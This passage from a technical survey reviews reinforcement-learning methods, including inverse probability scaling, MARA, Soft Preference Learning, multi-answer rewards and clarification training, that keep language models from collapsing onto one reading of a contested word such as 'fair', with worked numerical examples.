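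Kulkarni, Vepuri and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *MaD-RL*. They first taught a small model to write solutions to mathematics problems in five languages about equally often, then rewarded only correct answers, regardless of language. The model drifted towards Chinese on one set of problems and Spanish on another. Accuracy may have differed between languages, so the rewards were not necessarily equal.

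When rewards are equal, the ideal solution under a KL penalty keeps the reference model's proportions. Sinha and colleagues also argue that the penalty merely opposes this drift, which understates its effect on the ideal solution. But a real model may not be able to reach that solution. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that a weak penalty then favours whichever reachable model makes the fewest mistakes, however narrow its range of answers. Suppose the reference model splits its good answers A, B and C 60/30/10 and gets 2% of answers wrong, while the only alternative gives just A and gets 0.1% wrong. The narrow model scores higher when β, the penalty's weight, is below about 0.036.

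Many training programs also don't optimise the objective they state. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) shows that common ways of estimating the KL penalty bias the model's updates. One of these is standard in Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular algorithm that samples a group of answers to each prompt and compares their rewards. Formulas for the ideal solution are therefore only a guide to what a training run will produce.

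### Dividing the reward by the outcome's probability

To remove the advantage of common answers, Sinha and colleagues divide each reward by the current probability of its outcome, and treat that probability as a fixed number during the update. They call this inverse probability scaling. Write p for an outcome's probability and r for its reward. Each outcome now contributes p × r/p = r to the average, so the average scaled reward is the sum of all the rewards. The update becomes

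p × (r/p − sum of rewards) = r − p × sum of rewards

An outcome's score rises when its probability is below its reward divided by the sum of all outcomes' rewards, and falls when its probability is above that, so training settles where probabilities are proportional to rewards.

If A earns a reward of 1.0 and B and C earn 0.9 each, the rewards sum to 2.8, so the model ends at about 36/32/32, whether it started at 60/30/10 or 90/8/2. Standard training with β at 0.05 would turn the 60/30/10 start into 92/6/2. The new split keeps all three readings but doesn't match the population's 60/30/10, because the rewards measure how good the answers are, not how many people hold each reading.

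This update is the same as the one for soft labels if the label is the rewards rescaled to add up to 1. A developer who wants the population's split can therefore use the survey shares in place of the rewards. Kulkarni and colleagues derive such a method, in which each answer gets a reward equal to its category's target share divided by its current share, minus 1. If the target is 60/30/10 and the model is at 90/8/2, the rewards are −0.33 for A, 2.75 for B and 4 for C. They combine this with a reward for correctness. They tested the method with equal shares over five languages or three of them, but not with an uneven split like 60/30/10.

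Reward-proportional training also needs rewards with a meaningful zero. Adding 1 to every reward changes nothing under the usual KL-penalised objective, but under reward-proportional training it moves the split to 34/33/33. Preference comparisons only determine differences between scores, so an ordinary reward model doesn't provide that zero. Poor answers are a bigger problem, because if there were also 100 bad answers with a reward of 0.1 each, together they would get 78% of the probability. The method is therefore safest when unacceptable answers have a reward of exactly zero.

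In practice, the program estimates each outcome's probability by counting how often it appears in a group of sampled answers. Written explanations need a separate program to sort them by reading. If every differently worded text counted as its own outcome, each would appear once, and dividing all the rewards by the same number would have no effect. The method also can't boost a reading that is missing from the group. A group of 16 answers has a 19% chance of missing a reading that the model gives 10% of the time, and a 72% chance of missing one it gives 2% of the time.

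Sinha and colleagues tested the method on HypoSpace, a set of puzzles with many valid solutions, such as finding every arrangement of blocks that matches a view from above. They trained a 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 and measured the share of valid solutions it found over many attempts.

| Puzzle | Standard GRPO | With inverse probability scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Cause-and-effect diagrams | 16% | 44% |
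| Block structures | 32% | 90% |
| Logical rules | 10% | 61% |

These are large gains, though they don't measure what share of the model's attempts were valid. The method was also sensitive to its settings. On the cause-and-effect puzzles, it found 44% with the best of 15 combinations of group size and a limit on the scaling, but only 18% with the worst.

In another experiment, which bears more directly on readings, a program moved through a grid towards either of two equally rewarded end points, one reachable by 35 paths and the other by 7. After standard training, the program chose the first almost every time, while with inverse probability scaling it continued to reach both. It still used only a few of the paths to each. If end points are like readings and paths are like wordings, the method preserved the readings while the range of wordings narrowed, which is better for this purpose than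 the reverse.

Shekhawat, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Aware Reward Scaling*, replace the counts with an estimate of how crowded the area around each outcome is, so nobody has to define categories. They tested this on navigation and on prompts for generating images. Applying it to explanations of fairness would require a measure of distance between texts, and such measures can place explanations with opposite verdicts close together.

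### Correcting the target of the KL penalty

Sinha and colleagues study how the model changes during training, whereas GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, study the solution that perfect training would reach. They argue that with common settings this solution itself concentrates on few answers, so better optimisation cannot help. With β at 0.001, if two answers are equally probable before training and their rewards differ by 0.1, the higher-reward answer becomes about 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. When rewards are equal, no choice of β raises the probability of a rare answer relative to a common one.

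They also examine the idea that penalising forward KL (from the reference model to the new model) instead of the usual reverse KL would preserve variety. The ideal solution then has a different form:

new probability = β × reference probability ÷ (Λ − reward)

Here Λ is a number above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. The table shows the results of both formulas when the reference model gives three answers probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and their rewards are 1.0, 0.9 and 0.9.

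| β | Reverse KL penalty (A / B / C) | Forward KL penalty (A / B / C) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 80 / 15 / 5 | 77 / 17 / 6 |
| 0.05 | 92 / 6 / 2 | 85 / 11 / 4 |
| 0.01 | over 99.99 / under 0.01 / under 0.01 | 96 / 3 / 1 |
| 0.001 | practically 100 / 0 / 0 | 99.6 / 0.3 / 0.1 |

GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that coverage depends mainly on the strength of the penalty and on the sizes of the rewards and reference probabilities, not on the direction of KL. The table partly supports this, because probability concentrates on reading A in both columns as β falls. But at β = 0.01, reading C keeps about 1% under forward KL and almost nothing under reverse KL. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Choice of Divergence*, also argue that the type of penalty matters for variety. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, cite earlier experiments in which forward KL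 gave the most variety but reduced accuracy. Changing the direction seems worth trying, but it won't preserve rare readings when the penalty is very weak.

GX-Chen and colleagues' own remedy, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), changes the rewards so that the ideal solution gives every good answer the same probability. The developer sets a threshold for a good answer. Among the good answers, the program picks the one that the reference model finds most probable, called the anchor, and gives every good answer the reward

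anchor's reward + β × ln(anchor's reference probability ÷ the answer's reference probability)

With β at 0.05 and a threshold of 0.9, A is the anchor and keeps its reward of 1.0. B's reward rises to 1.035 and C's to 1.090, which exactly offsets their lower starting probabilities, so the solution gives each answer one-third. With a threshold of 0.95, only A counts as good, and the solution is again 92% A, 6% B and 2% C. The threshold therefore determines which readings the model keeps. For tasks without checkable answers, the researchers suggest setting it so that a top percentage of the sampled rewards counts as good.

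MARA equalises probability across texts rather than across readings. If reading A had six wordings and readings B and C had one each, equal probability for all eight texts would give A 75% and B and C 12.5% each. Longer texts also tend to have lower probabilities, so the correction can favour them.

In a simple test, GX-Chen and colleagues asked a model to choose "1" or "2" at random and rewarded both answers equally. All but one of the standard runs settled on one number, usually 1, while many of the MARA runs gave both about equally often. They then trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on open-ended chat requests.

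| Measure | Before training | GRPO | MARA, reverse KL | MARA, forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of word sequences | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Average distance in meaning | 0.220 | 0.193 | 0.186 | 0.193 |
| Functionally distinct answers out of ten | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.1 | 4.6 |
| Quality score from a separate reward model | 1.17 | 1.32 | 1.45 | 1.60 |

Quality did not suffer, but the evidence that answers became more varied in meaning is weak. MARA made the wording more varied than GRPO did, but the average distance in meaning stayed below its level before training. The number of distinct answers rose noticeably only with forward KL, and each figure in the forward KL row has a standard error of about 0.25.

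### Separating the two parts of the penalty

The usual KL penalty does two jobs. Its cross-entropy part discourages answers that the reference model finds improbable, and its entropy part rewards the new model for spreading its answers out. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, give each part its own weight, in a method they call Soft Preference Learning. The objective becomes

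average reward + α × entropy − β × cross-entropy with the reference model

and the solution makes an answer's probability proportional to

(reference probability)^(β/α) × exp(reward/α)

Setting α equal to β gives the standard objective. In the paper's example, 80% of raters prefer one answer and 20% prefer the other. If the reference model has no preference and α and β are both 0.1, the standard solution raises the four-to-one odds to the tenth power, which makes them about a million to one. With α at 1, the odds stay at four to one and the model matches the raters' split.

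With three answers, the match depends on the reward model, because the method reproduces the reward model's mistakes about the population. In the earlier election, 60% of people put A first, but the Bradley–Terry model scores B highest. With α at 1 and a neutral reference model, the method would therefore give A about 40%, B about 46% and the third answer about 14%.

Raising α flattens the standard solution's probability distribution over whole answers. For three answers with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.9 and β at 0.05, an α of 0.1 changes their probabilities from 92/6/2 percent to 71/18/11, and an α of 0.2 changes them to 53/27/20. An ordinary temperature setting flattens the distribution over each token, so small errors accumulate over a long answer. When Slocum and colleagues raised the temperature of a DPO model to 1.4, some of its stories broke down into non-words. With α at twice β, their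 method also increased variety but did much less damage to the text.

On a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, Soft Preference Learning gave a better trade-off between variety and quality than temperature alone in all nine pairings of three variety measures with three quality measures. In six of them, it also beat more careful sampling methods. Quality still fell as α rose. The best results came from settings between standard training and full proportionality, possibly because much of the disagreement in the training data was noise. Raters disagreed on 37% of comparisons in that dataset, and a model that reproduces their disagreements may be reproducing mistakes.

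The method also had mixed effects on mathematics problems. On hard school problems, with 128 attempts each, it beat standard DPO by 10%, since trying different approaches helps when most fail. On easy and medium problems, standard DPO did best. Contested questions aren't much like either case, because a user asking about fairness isn't looking for one correct answer among many attempts.

### Choosing rare good answers as examples

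Diverse Preference Optimization leaves the training objective alone and changes the pairs of answers it learns from. In standard DPO, the developer often takes the highest-scoring of several sampled answers as the preferred one and the lowest-scoring as the rejected one. Lanchantin and colleagues instead

1. sample a pool of answers to the prompt and score them with a reward model
2. put the answers near the top of the range of scores in one set and those near the bottom in another
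3. take the most unusual answer from the top set as the preferred one, and the least unusual from the bottom set as the rejected one
4. train on these pairs with DPO.

The developer chooses how wide each set is. If rewards in the pool run from 0.2 to 1.0, a width of 10% limits the top set to answers scoring at least 0.92, so B and C, at 0.9, can never become preferred examples. A width of 30% lowers the minimum to 0.76 and admits them. Some quality threshold is necessary because models can earn a reward for being different in useless ways. *Forty Shades of Blue* gives switching languages, verbosity and irrelevant answers as examples, and its method also rewards variety only above a quality threshold.

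Lanchantin and colleagues measured how unusual an answer was by its probability under the model, the rarity of its words, or the judgment of another language model. The first two measures could both favor an odd phrasing of reading A over a plain statement of reading C. The method accepts any measure, so a developer could instead use a program that identifies which reading an answer gives.

In the first test, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model invented people, giving each a first name, a city of birth and a job. Before training, the number of different values averaged 24% of the number of valid outputs. Standard DPO with freshly sampled answers reduced this share to 9%, while the new method raised it to 54%, with about the same quality score. The paper's headline gain of 45.6% is the difference between the last two figures in percentage points.

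When the model listed five words for a story with a given title, a width of 30% gave 74.6% more unique words than DPO, at a cost of 6.4% in the quality score. For full stories written from those words, the price of further variety was clear:

| Training | Unique words | Quality score |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 766 | 0.161 |
| Standard DPO | 708 | 0.164 |
| New method, width 10% | 737 | 0.163 |
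| New method, width 30% | 814 | 0.160 |
| New method, width 50% | 921 | 0.153 |

The choice of measure also had a large effect. In the five-word task, selecting answers by probability raised the number of unique words by 35% over the original model, while selecting those that another language model judged unusual raised it by only 2%. The judge may have selected for unusual ideas rather than unusual words, in which case counting words would miss most of its effect.

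### What the experiments counted as different

These methods pursue variety, but their tests define it in ways that matter a great deal for contested concepts.

| Experiment | What counted as different | What this measures |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzles (Sinha and colleagues) | Valid solutions that aren't equivalent | Meaning |
| Mathematics solutions (Kulkarni and colleagues) | The language of the solution | Form |
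| Chat requests (GX-Chen and colleagues) | Word sequences, distance in meaning, functionally distinct answers | Wording and meaning |
| Chat requests (Slocum and colleagues) | Distance in meaning, logical disagreement, varied content | Mostly meaning |
| Invented people and stories (Lanchantin and colleagues) | Names, cities, jobs and words | Details and wording |

The puzzles give the strongest evidence of varied meaning, because a program could check both that a solution was valid and that it differed from the others. No such program exists for "fair", but the measure of logical disagreement is closer to the hiring question. GPT-4o-mini rated how much the answers in groups of four agreed, so opposite verdicts on the written test should count as different even if they share most of their words. The measure could still miss the difference between B and C, which reject the same rule for different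 reasons.

### Variety, frequency and legitimacy

A model can give varied answers without giving each one as often as people do, and it can do both while presenting a reading that no reasonable person would defend. The running example therefore treats variety, matching people's frequencies and defensibility as separate aims. All the models below start from a reference model that gives three answers with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. Their rewards are 1.0, 0.9 and 0.9, respectively. β is 0.05 in every method that uses it.

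| Objective | A / B / C | Total variation from the population |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92 / 6 / 2 | 0.32 |
| Inverse probability scaling, no KL penalty | 36 / 32 / 32 | 0.24 |
| MARA, threshold 0.9 | 33 / 33 / 33 | 0.27 |
| Soft Preference Learning, α = 0.1 | 71 / 18 / 11 | 0.12 |

MARA gives the most even variety, while Soft Preference Learning comes closest to the population's frequencies, partly because the reference model happened to match them. With a reference model at 90/8/2, the same setting would give about 86/9/5, which is 0.26 from the population. A developer who needs particular frequencies should specify them directly, as Kulkarni and colleagues do.

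Every figure in the table would be the same if C were an indefensible reading, such as a prejudice, that the reward model mistakenly scored at 0.9. The methods that protect rare answers would then protect it too, so the developer has to make sure that indefensible answers score below the threshold, or at zero.

As with soft labels, an employer who asks once still gets one answer, which may not mention that "fair" has any other reading.

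## Training a model to list the readings or ask which is meant

To show an employer that "fair" has several readings, a model has to list them in one response or ask which one the employer means. Reinforcement learning normally scores one answer per response, so a model gets no extra reward for mentioning the others. A developer can instead score a whole set of answers together, which directly trains for Overton pluralism, or reward a well-timed question.

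### Scoring a list of interpretations

In *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, Saparina and Lapata (2025) trained a model to list up to five interpretations of a request, with an answer for each. One test item has a passage about the history of Silesia, followed by the questions "When did Bohemia rule there?" and "What other state ruled it?" The second question could refer to the state before Bohemia, the state after it, or the ruler in the 14th century. A good response gives Greater Moravia, the early Polish state and the Holy Roman Empire, and explains which interpretation leads to each.

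The training data needs only the acceptable answers, not the interpretations behind them. That makes it fairly cheap to collect, because raters who understand a question differently often give different answers. A program pairs the model's answers with these reference answers and calculates a reward:

- For an ambiguous question, which has several reference answers, the reward is recall: the total similarity of the pairs divided by the number of reference answers.
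- For a clear question, which has one reference answer, the reward is precision: the similarity of the pair divided by the number of answers the model gave.

If the reference answers are complete, recall corresponds to coverage and precision to validity. Two database queries have a similarity of 1 if they return the same result and 0 otherwise. For ordinary text, similarity depends on how many words overlap. Each answer can belong to only one pair, and the program chooses the pairing with the highest total similarity.

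Suppose the reference answers to the hiring question give a verdict and a reason for each of readings A, B and C. The model gives A, then A again in other words, then B. The similarities below are invented.

| Model's answer | Reference A | Reference B | Reference C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading A | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Reading A, reworded | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Reading B | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.3 |

The best pairing matches the first answer with A, the third with B and the second with C, so the reward is (0.8 + 0.9 + 0.2) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.63. If each answer could match the reference it most resembled, the reward would be (0.8 + 0.7 + 0.9) ÷ 3 = 0.80, and repeating A would be rewarded almost as much as adding C. With one-to-one matching, replacing the repeated answer with a version of C that has a similarity of 0.8 raises the reward from 0.63 to 0.83.

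This protects reading C only if the reference answers include reasons. Saparina and Lapata call a question ambiguous only if its interpretations lead to different answers. If the references for the hiring question were just "fair" and "unfair", a model that gave A and B would earn the full reward without mentioning C. Word overlap is also a poor measure for reasons, because "the rule is fair to applicants" and "the rule is unfair to applicants" have opposite meanings but share five of their six words.

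### What stops the model from padding its list

Recall never falls when the model adds another answer, so a response with readings A, B and C and two worthless extras would earn as much as one with only the three readings. The main deterrent is the precision reward on clear questions, where one right answer among five earns 0.2 instead of 1. But a model that can recognise ambiguous questions can still pad its lists on those questions without losing reward.

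The strength of the deterrent depends on the mix of training questions. Saparina and Lapata repeated the ambiguous examples until they made up three-quarters of the data. If a model can't tell ambiguous questions from unambiguous ones, and each ambiguous question has two reference answers, always giving one right answer would earn an average of 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 1 ≈ 0.63. Always giving five answers that include all the right ones would earn 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.80. In the original conversational dataset, where only 11% of the questions were ambiguous, the same strategies would earn about 0.94 and 0.29.

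The experimental results are consistent with this calculation. Without the repeated examples, the model found every reference answer for 15.5% of ambiguous conversational questions, down from 61%, while its precision rose from 53.5% to 81.3%. A developer therefore partly determines how readily a model lists readings by choosing what share of the training questions have more than one reading.

The remaining limits are weak. The prompt allows at most five interpretations, and the training algorithm reduces the reward for very long responses, but a model can easily give five short answers without exceeding either limit.

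The table shows results on ambiguous questions for Qwen3 models with 4 billion and 235 billion parameters. "All found" is the share of questions for which the model gave every reference answer.

| Model | Conversation: all found | Conversation: precision | Database: all found | Database: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, prompted to list interpretations | 45.5% | 42.7% | 3.8% | 30.8% |
| 235B, same prompt | 45.5% | 47.0% | 18.3% | 48.9% |
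| 4B, fine-tuned on reference answers | 20.3% | 70.3% | 58.8% | 75.6% |
| 4B, reinforcement learning | 61.0% | 53.5% | 74.1% | 77.5% |

The gains in coverage are large, and prompting alone couldn't match them with a much bigger model or with GPT-5.4, which found every answer to only 16% of the ambiguous database questions. Sampling ten separate answers from the untrained 4B model never produced the full set of answers to any of these questions, so repeated sampling can't replace this training. The method also worked on a second database benchmark that the researchers left out of training, where the model found every answer to 49% of the questions, compared with 9% after fine-tuning.

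Padding remained a problem in conversation. On clear conversational questions, precision was 40.6% before reinforcement learning and 40.7% after it, so the precision reward had no visible effect. On clear database questions, precision rose from 18.8% to 74.7%, perhaps because comparing query results gives a much more reliable reward than counting shared words. The model still repeated itself sometimes on database questions. When asked for horror films and thrillers with a budget of 20 million, it listed five interpretations, four of which applied the budget in the same way. A program can remove such repeats by running the queries, but it has no equally simple way to check five explanations of fairness for repeats.

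A developer could discourage padding by including precision in the reward for ambiguous questions too. The list of reference answers would then have to be complete, because the program would penalise any legitimate reading missing from it. For a word like "fair", penalising a legitimate reading is probably worse than allowing padding, because an employer can ignore a weak fourth reading but can't consider one that the response leaves out.

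### Giving each answer a confidence

In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) also reward sets of answers, using a method they call Multi-Answer RL. The model reasons once, then gives a fixed number of answers, usually three. It earns one point for each answer in the accepted set, and a separate formatting reward encourages the answers to differ.

One test used DDXPlus, a medical dataset in which each patient's symptoms come with a list of plausible diagnoses. The researchers compared the method with ordinary reinforcement learning, drawing three responses from the model trained the ordinary way to make a set.

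| Training and prompt | Average number correct per set of three | Accuracy of a single answer |
|---|---|---|
| Trained for one answer, sampled three times | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Trained for one answer, prompted for three | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| Trained for three answers | 0.79 | 0.42 |

The set of diagnoses improved as a whole, but the first diagnosis was less accurate than the ordinary model's. This drop may come from the list format more than from the new reward, because accuracy fell just as far when the researchers only prompted the ordinary model for three answers. On programming problems, however, training for three answers raised the accuracy of the first from 0.29 to 0.49.

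A second version of the method asks the model to attach a confidence to every answer, and subtracts a penalty based on the Brier score. For each answer, the penalty is the squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. The program averages the penalties over the set. If an answer has a probability p of being correct and the model reports a confidence q, the expected penalty is

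p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The first term is zero only when q equals p, and the second doesn't depend on the model's report. The model therefore does best by reporting the actual probability that each answer will count as correct.

For the hiring question, that probability depends on how the developer defines "correct". If every legitimate reading counts as correct, all three should get a confidence of 1. If the correct reading is the one a randomly chosen rater gives, the confidences should be 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The table gives the expected penalty for both sets of confidences under each definition.

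| Reported confidences (A / B / C) | All legitimate readings are correct | One random rater's reading is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 / 1 / 1 | 0 | 0.67 |
| 0.6 / 0.3 / 0.1 | 0.49 | 0.18 |

The first definition trains the model to judge whether a reading is legitimate, so it would teach the model to give a low number to a prejudice that many people share. The second would not, because it trains the model to estimate how popular a reading is.

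Models may also find the first definition harder to learn. Puri and colleagues noticed that their model tended to make its confidences add up to 1. Training didn't remove this tendency, which hurt calibration on trivia questions with missing information, where the right answer was often absent from the set and the total should have been lower. The confidences for three legitimate readings should add up to 3, but a model with the same tendency might give each reading a third, which looks like doubt about all of them.

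On DDXPlus, the Brier penalty reduced the average gap between the model's confidence in its first diagnosis and how often that diagnosis was on the patient's list from 0.16 to 0.01. Coverage rose from 0.65 to 0.77 correct diagnoses per set, and single-answer accuracy fell from 0.55 to 0.43. Both changes were similar to those in the first version.

Confidences also offer a partial remedy for padding. The model has to give three answers even when only one is right, so some padding is unavoidable, but a wrong answer with a confidence of 0 adds nothing to the Brier penalty. An interface could then hide that answer. This is safe only under the first definition, since under the second the hidden answer might be a legitimate minority reading.

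### Covering views on social questions

*Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* applies a similar reward to questions that are closer to disputes about fairness. Its data come from ValuePrism, a collection of social situations for which a language model wrote the relevant values, rights and duties, and people reviewed them. Many of these perspectives repeated one another. In one example, a legal and a moral perspective both amounted to a concern for property rights. The researchers used language models to remove duplicates and to write more perspectives where few remained, which people again reviewed. This left about 30,800 situations with at least five perspectives each.

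They first fine-tuned small models on 16,000 example responses, each with a list of perspectives followed by a readable summary. Reinforcement learning then used a reward with three parts:

- up to 1.5 for coverage, the share of reference perspectives that the list matches
- up to 0.3 for uniqueness, the share of listed perspectives that don't repeat one another
- up to 0.2 for following the format.

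A program matches perspectives by similarity in meaning, accepting a pair only if each perspective is the other's closest match and their similarity is at least 0.70. On a test with hand-written paraphrases, the program matched every perspective correctly in 94% of cases, compared with 82% for the best language model tried as a judge. Such programs are known to be weak at handling perspectives that use similar words to reach opposite verdicts, and the test didn't focus on these.

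The coverage reward rises in steps and reaches its maximum at 80%. A response that matches eight of ten perspectives therefore gets the same coverage reward as one that matches all ten, so the model can omit the two rarest without lowering this reward. But with only three readings, leaving out C would lower it from 1.5 to 1.2.

The uniqueness term in the reward mainly affected length, which levelled off during training even though the reward did not penalise long responses. Without the term, coverage was almost the same, but responses kept growing as the model listed more near-duplicates. Raising the term's weight to equal that of coverage lowered the main coverage score from 54.6 to 43.7 on situations with five perspectives. The reward has no term for validity. An indefensible perspective that differs from all the others counts as fully unique, so only the fine-tuning examples and the original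 model's existing tendencies discourage it.

The researchers evaluated the trained models with another program, which estimates the probability that a response implies each reference perspective. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model averaged 21.0 out of 100 with an ordinary prompt and 27.3 with an instruction to give several perspectives. After training, it scored 47.2 without that instruction. GPT-5.4 with the explicit instruction and Modular Pluralism, the earlier system that combines community models, both scored 39.2.

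These scores measure agreement with machine-written lists like those the models trained on. A better test is OP-Bench, which has 60 questions and groups the opinions that real users wrote about each one. A language model judges how well a response represents the groups. Qwen3 scored 0.428 after training and 0.337 with explicit prompting, while GPT-5.4 scored 0.441. The training clearly helps the small model, but the lead it had over the large model on the machine-written lists disappears on this test.

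The advantage over Modular Pluralism also depends partly on which program detects the implied perspectives. When the researchers switched to a different one, two of their three smallest models scored slightly below Modular Pluralism on situations with ten perspectives. Values, rights and duties also differ slightly from readings, since a response could mention several of them while applying only reading A.

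### Why models rarely ask

A model can leave the choice of reading to the user by asking which one is meant before answering. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested how often ten models do this, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using 1,000 AmbigQA questions, 575 of them ambiguous. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models correctly flagged 60 to 80% of the ambiguous ones. When they were given just the question, over 95% of responses typically contained an answer, and even the models that asked most often sought clarification in only about 5% of cases. The models asked for clarification even less often when they were also given relevant Wikipedia passages.

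The paper's title suggests that models know about the ambiguity and hide it, which slightly overstates the evidence. Many of the same models also called clear questions ambiguous, so part of their success came from a tendency to say "ambiguous" when asked. But the gap between 60% and 5% is too large for this tendency to explain all of it.

Newer models behave similarly. In *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (Dutta, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 talked with a simulated user who had one interpretation in mind and revealed it only when a model asked or guessed wrong. Without special instructions, both models usually tried to answer immediately. Only about three in ten AmbigQA conversations avoided both wrong assumptions and needless questions.

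Su and Cardie suggest that training rewards responses that people rate as helpful, which discourages models from showing uncertainty. A rater who compares "Yes, the rule is fair" with "Do you mean the same rule for everyone, or equal results?" may well prefer the answer to the question, especially if the rater also holds reading A. The benefit of asking appears only after the user replies.

### Training a model to ask

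Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, base preferences on two turns of conversation instead of one. They simulate the turns that follow each response, so a clarifying question gets credit for the better answer it makes possible. On question-answering tasks, training on these preferences worked better than training on standard single-turn preferences, and it could also teach a model when not to ask.

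For the hiring question, an immediate answer based on reading A suits 60% of users. A good clarifying question followed by a faithful answer could suit all of them, but would take one more exchange. Single-turn preferences reflect the inconvenience of the extra exchange but not the benefit of the answer that follows.

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Clarify*, simulate whole conversations during training. Their method, Action-Based Contrastive Self-Training (ACT), modifies DPO and needs conversations in which each turn carries a label saying whether the right action was to answer or to clarify. It works as follows:

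1. Take the assistant's real response as the preferred example, and have a language model write one that takes the opposite action as the rejected example.
2. During training, sample a new response from the model itself. If it takes the wrong action, it becomes the rejected example.
3. If it takes the right action, let a simulated user reply to any clarifying question, and continue until the model gives an answer.
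4. Compare that answer with the correct one. A successful conversation becomes the preferred example and a failed one becomes the rejected example.
5. Update the model with the usual DPO loss.

Step 4 matters because a model can be right to ask a question but ask a useless one. For example, a model that asked the employer "Could you tell me more?" might still answer from the wrong reading.

The researchers tested ACT on PACIFIC, a set of conversations about financial tables and text. With 50 training conversations, the ACT model scored 82.2 out of 100 at choosing between answering and clarifying, compared with 69.0 for ordinary fine-tuning and 59.4 for standard DPO. On answers given after a clarification, it scored 57.2, compared with 43.5 for fine-tuning and 35.6 for DPO. With 250 conversations, ACT's advantages shrank to a few points, so the method is most useful when labelled conversations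 are scarce.

A model also has to learn when a question only looks ambiguous. *A Small Model Asks Better* (He, Popa and Danilevsky, 2026) introduces a dataset of about 3,900 conversations that includes such cases. If a user has been discussing several phones and asks "Which one has the best battery life?", the user wants a comparison, so the model shouldn't ask "Which phone do you mean?" Small fine-tuned models made this distinction more accurately than much larger prompted ones, with up to 96.6% accuracy, but accuracy on borderline cases dropped sharply when training left out these examples. A dataset about fairness would need similar examples, such as an employer who has already said "judge it by equal results" and shouldn't be asked which kind of fairness they mean.

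A model can also ask too often. When Dutta and colleagues told GPT-5.4 to ask whenever it detected ambiguity, wrong assumptions on AmbigQA fell from 0.81 to 0.28 per conversation. But the average conversation grew from 1.9 to 4.2 turns, and the model asked for information it already had or had already requested 1.83 times per conversation, up from 0.12. A prompt refined using records of these mistakes struck a better balance between assuming and asking, with 0.68 wrong assumptions per conversation and an average of 2.1 turns. The same counts could be used as penalties in training, though the researchers tested only prompts.

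Evidence on whether listing works better than asking is limited. On the conversational dataset, the answers from Saparina and Lapata's model had an average similarity of 83.0 to the references, compared with 75.1 for ACT. The two systems started from different base models, so the training method may not explain the gap. In a separate comparison, their model found every answer for 74% of ambiguous database questions when it listed interpretations, but only 63% when it asked a clarifying question and answered each simulated reply. However, the model had not been trained to ask, and some failures occurred because simulated users missed an interpretation.

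### From missing details to contested concepts

Most of these experiments concern details that the user left out, such as a person, a time or a database condition. One of Su and Cardie's examples, "Who played Annie?", has a single correct answer once the user says whether they mean the 1982, 1999 or 2014 version.

The simulated users in the clarification experiments always have one reading in mind, and the reward depends on reaching the answer that fits it. A model trained this way might learn to ask "Which kind of fairness do you mean?" and accept any reply as final, even though an employer may want help choosing a reading.

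Some methods also define interpretations in a way that would lose a reading. *What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) treats two clarified versions of a question as equivalent if they have the same answer. This makes sense for "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?", where all clarifications that point to the 1967 film should count as one. For the hiring question, "Is it fair in the sense of equal results?" and "Is it fair in the sense of repairing past disadvantage?" both have the answer "no", so readings B and C would merge.

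Their main argument does apply to contested concepts. They distinguish the answers a question allows from those a particular model can supply, which were far fewer even for the strongest model they tested. To estimate which answers a model can supply, they ask it to list possible answers, write a clarified question for each, and answer those questions afresh. An answer counts only if the model reliably gives it again. The number of answers that count then helps determine whether the model should answer, ask or abstain. Similarly, a model that can explain only reading A of a concept won't recognize a need to ask which reading is meant. Training it to ask more often won't help until it has also learned to give readings B and C.

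Listing the readings depends less than asking does on the user having decided which one they mean, and *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* at least uses questions about values. A developer could combine its approach with Saparina and Lapata's by writing reference answers that each state a reading, a reason and a verdict, and rewarding the model for covering all three. No published experiment described here has done this for readings of a single contested word.

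### The cost to the user

A model can commit to one reading, list several, or ask the user which is meant. The best choice for the user depends on how much time each option takes and how much harm a wrong guess does. Suppose a user needs 10 seconds for each extra reading listed and 30 seconds to deal with a clarifying question. If the model commits, it chooses reading A, and a user who wanted another reading loses some time before noticing. The table gives the average time lost per user, in seconds. All the figures are invented.

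| How users split (A / B / C) | Time lost to a wrong reading | Commit to A | List all three | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 / 30 / 10 | 20 seconds | 8 | 20 | 30 |
| 60 / 30 / 10 | 5 minutes | 120 | 20 | 30 |
| 90 / 8 / 2 | 5 minutes | 30 | 20 | 30 |

It is reasonable for a model to commit to one reading when mistakes are minor and easy to notice. If someone asks for a "fair" way to decide who washes up, a coin toss is a fine answer, and anyone who disagrees can say so. When a mistake would be serious, listing the readings or asking which is meant is worth the extra time, even if most users share one reading.

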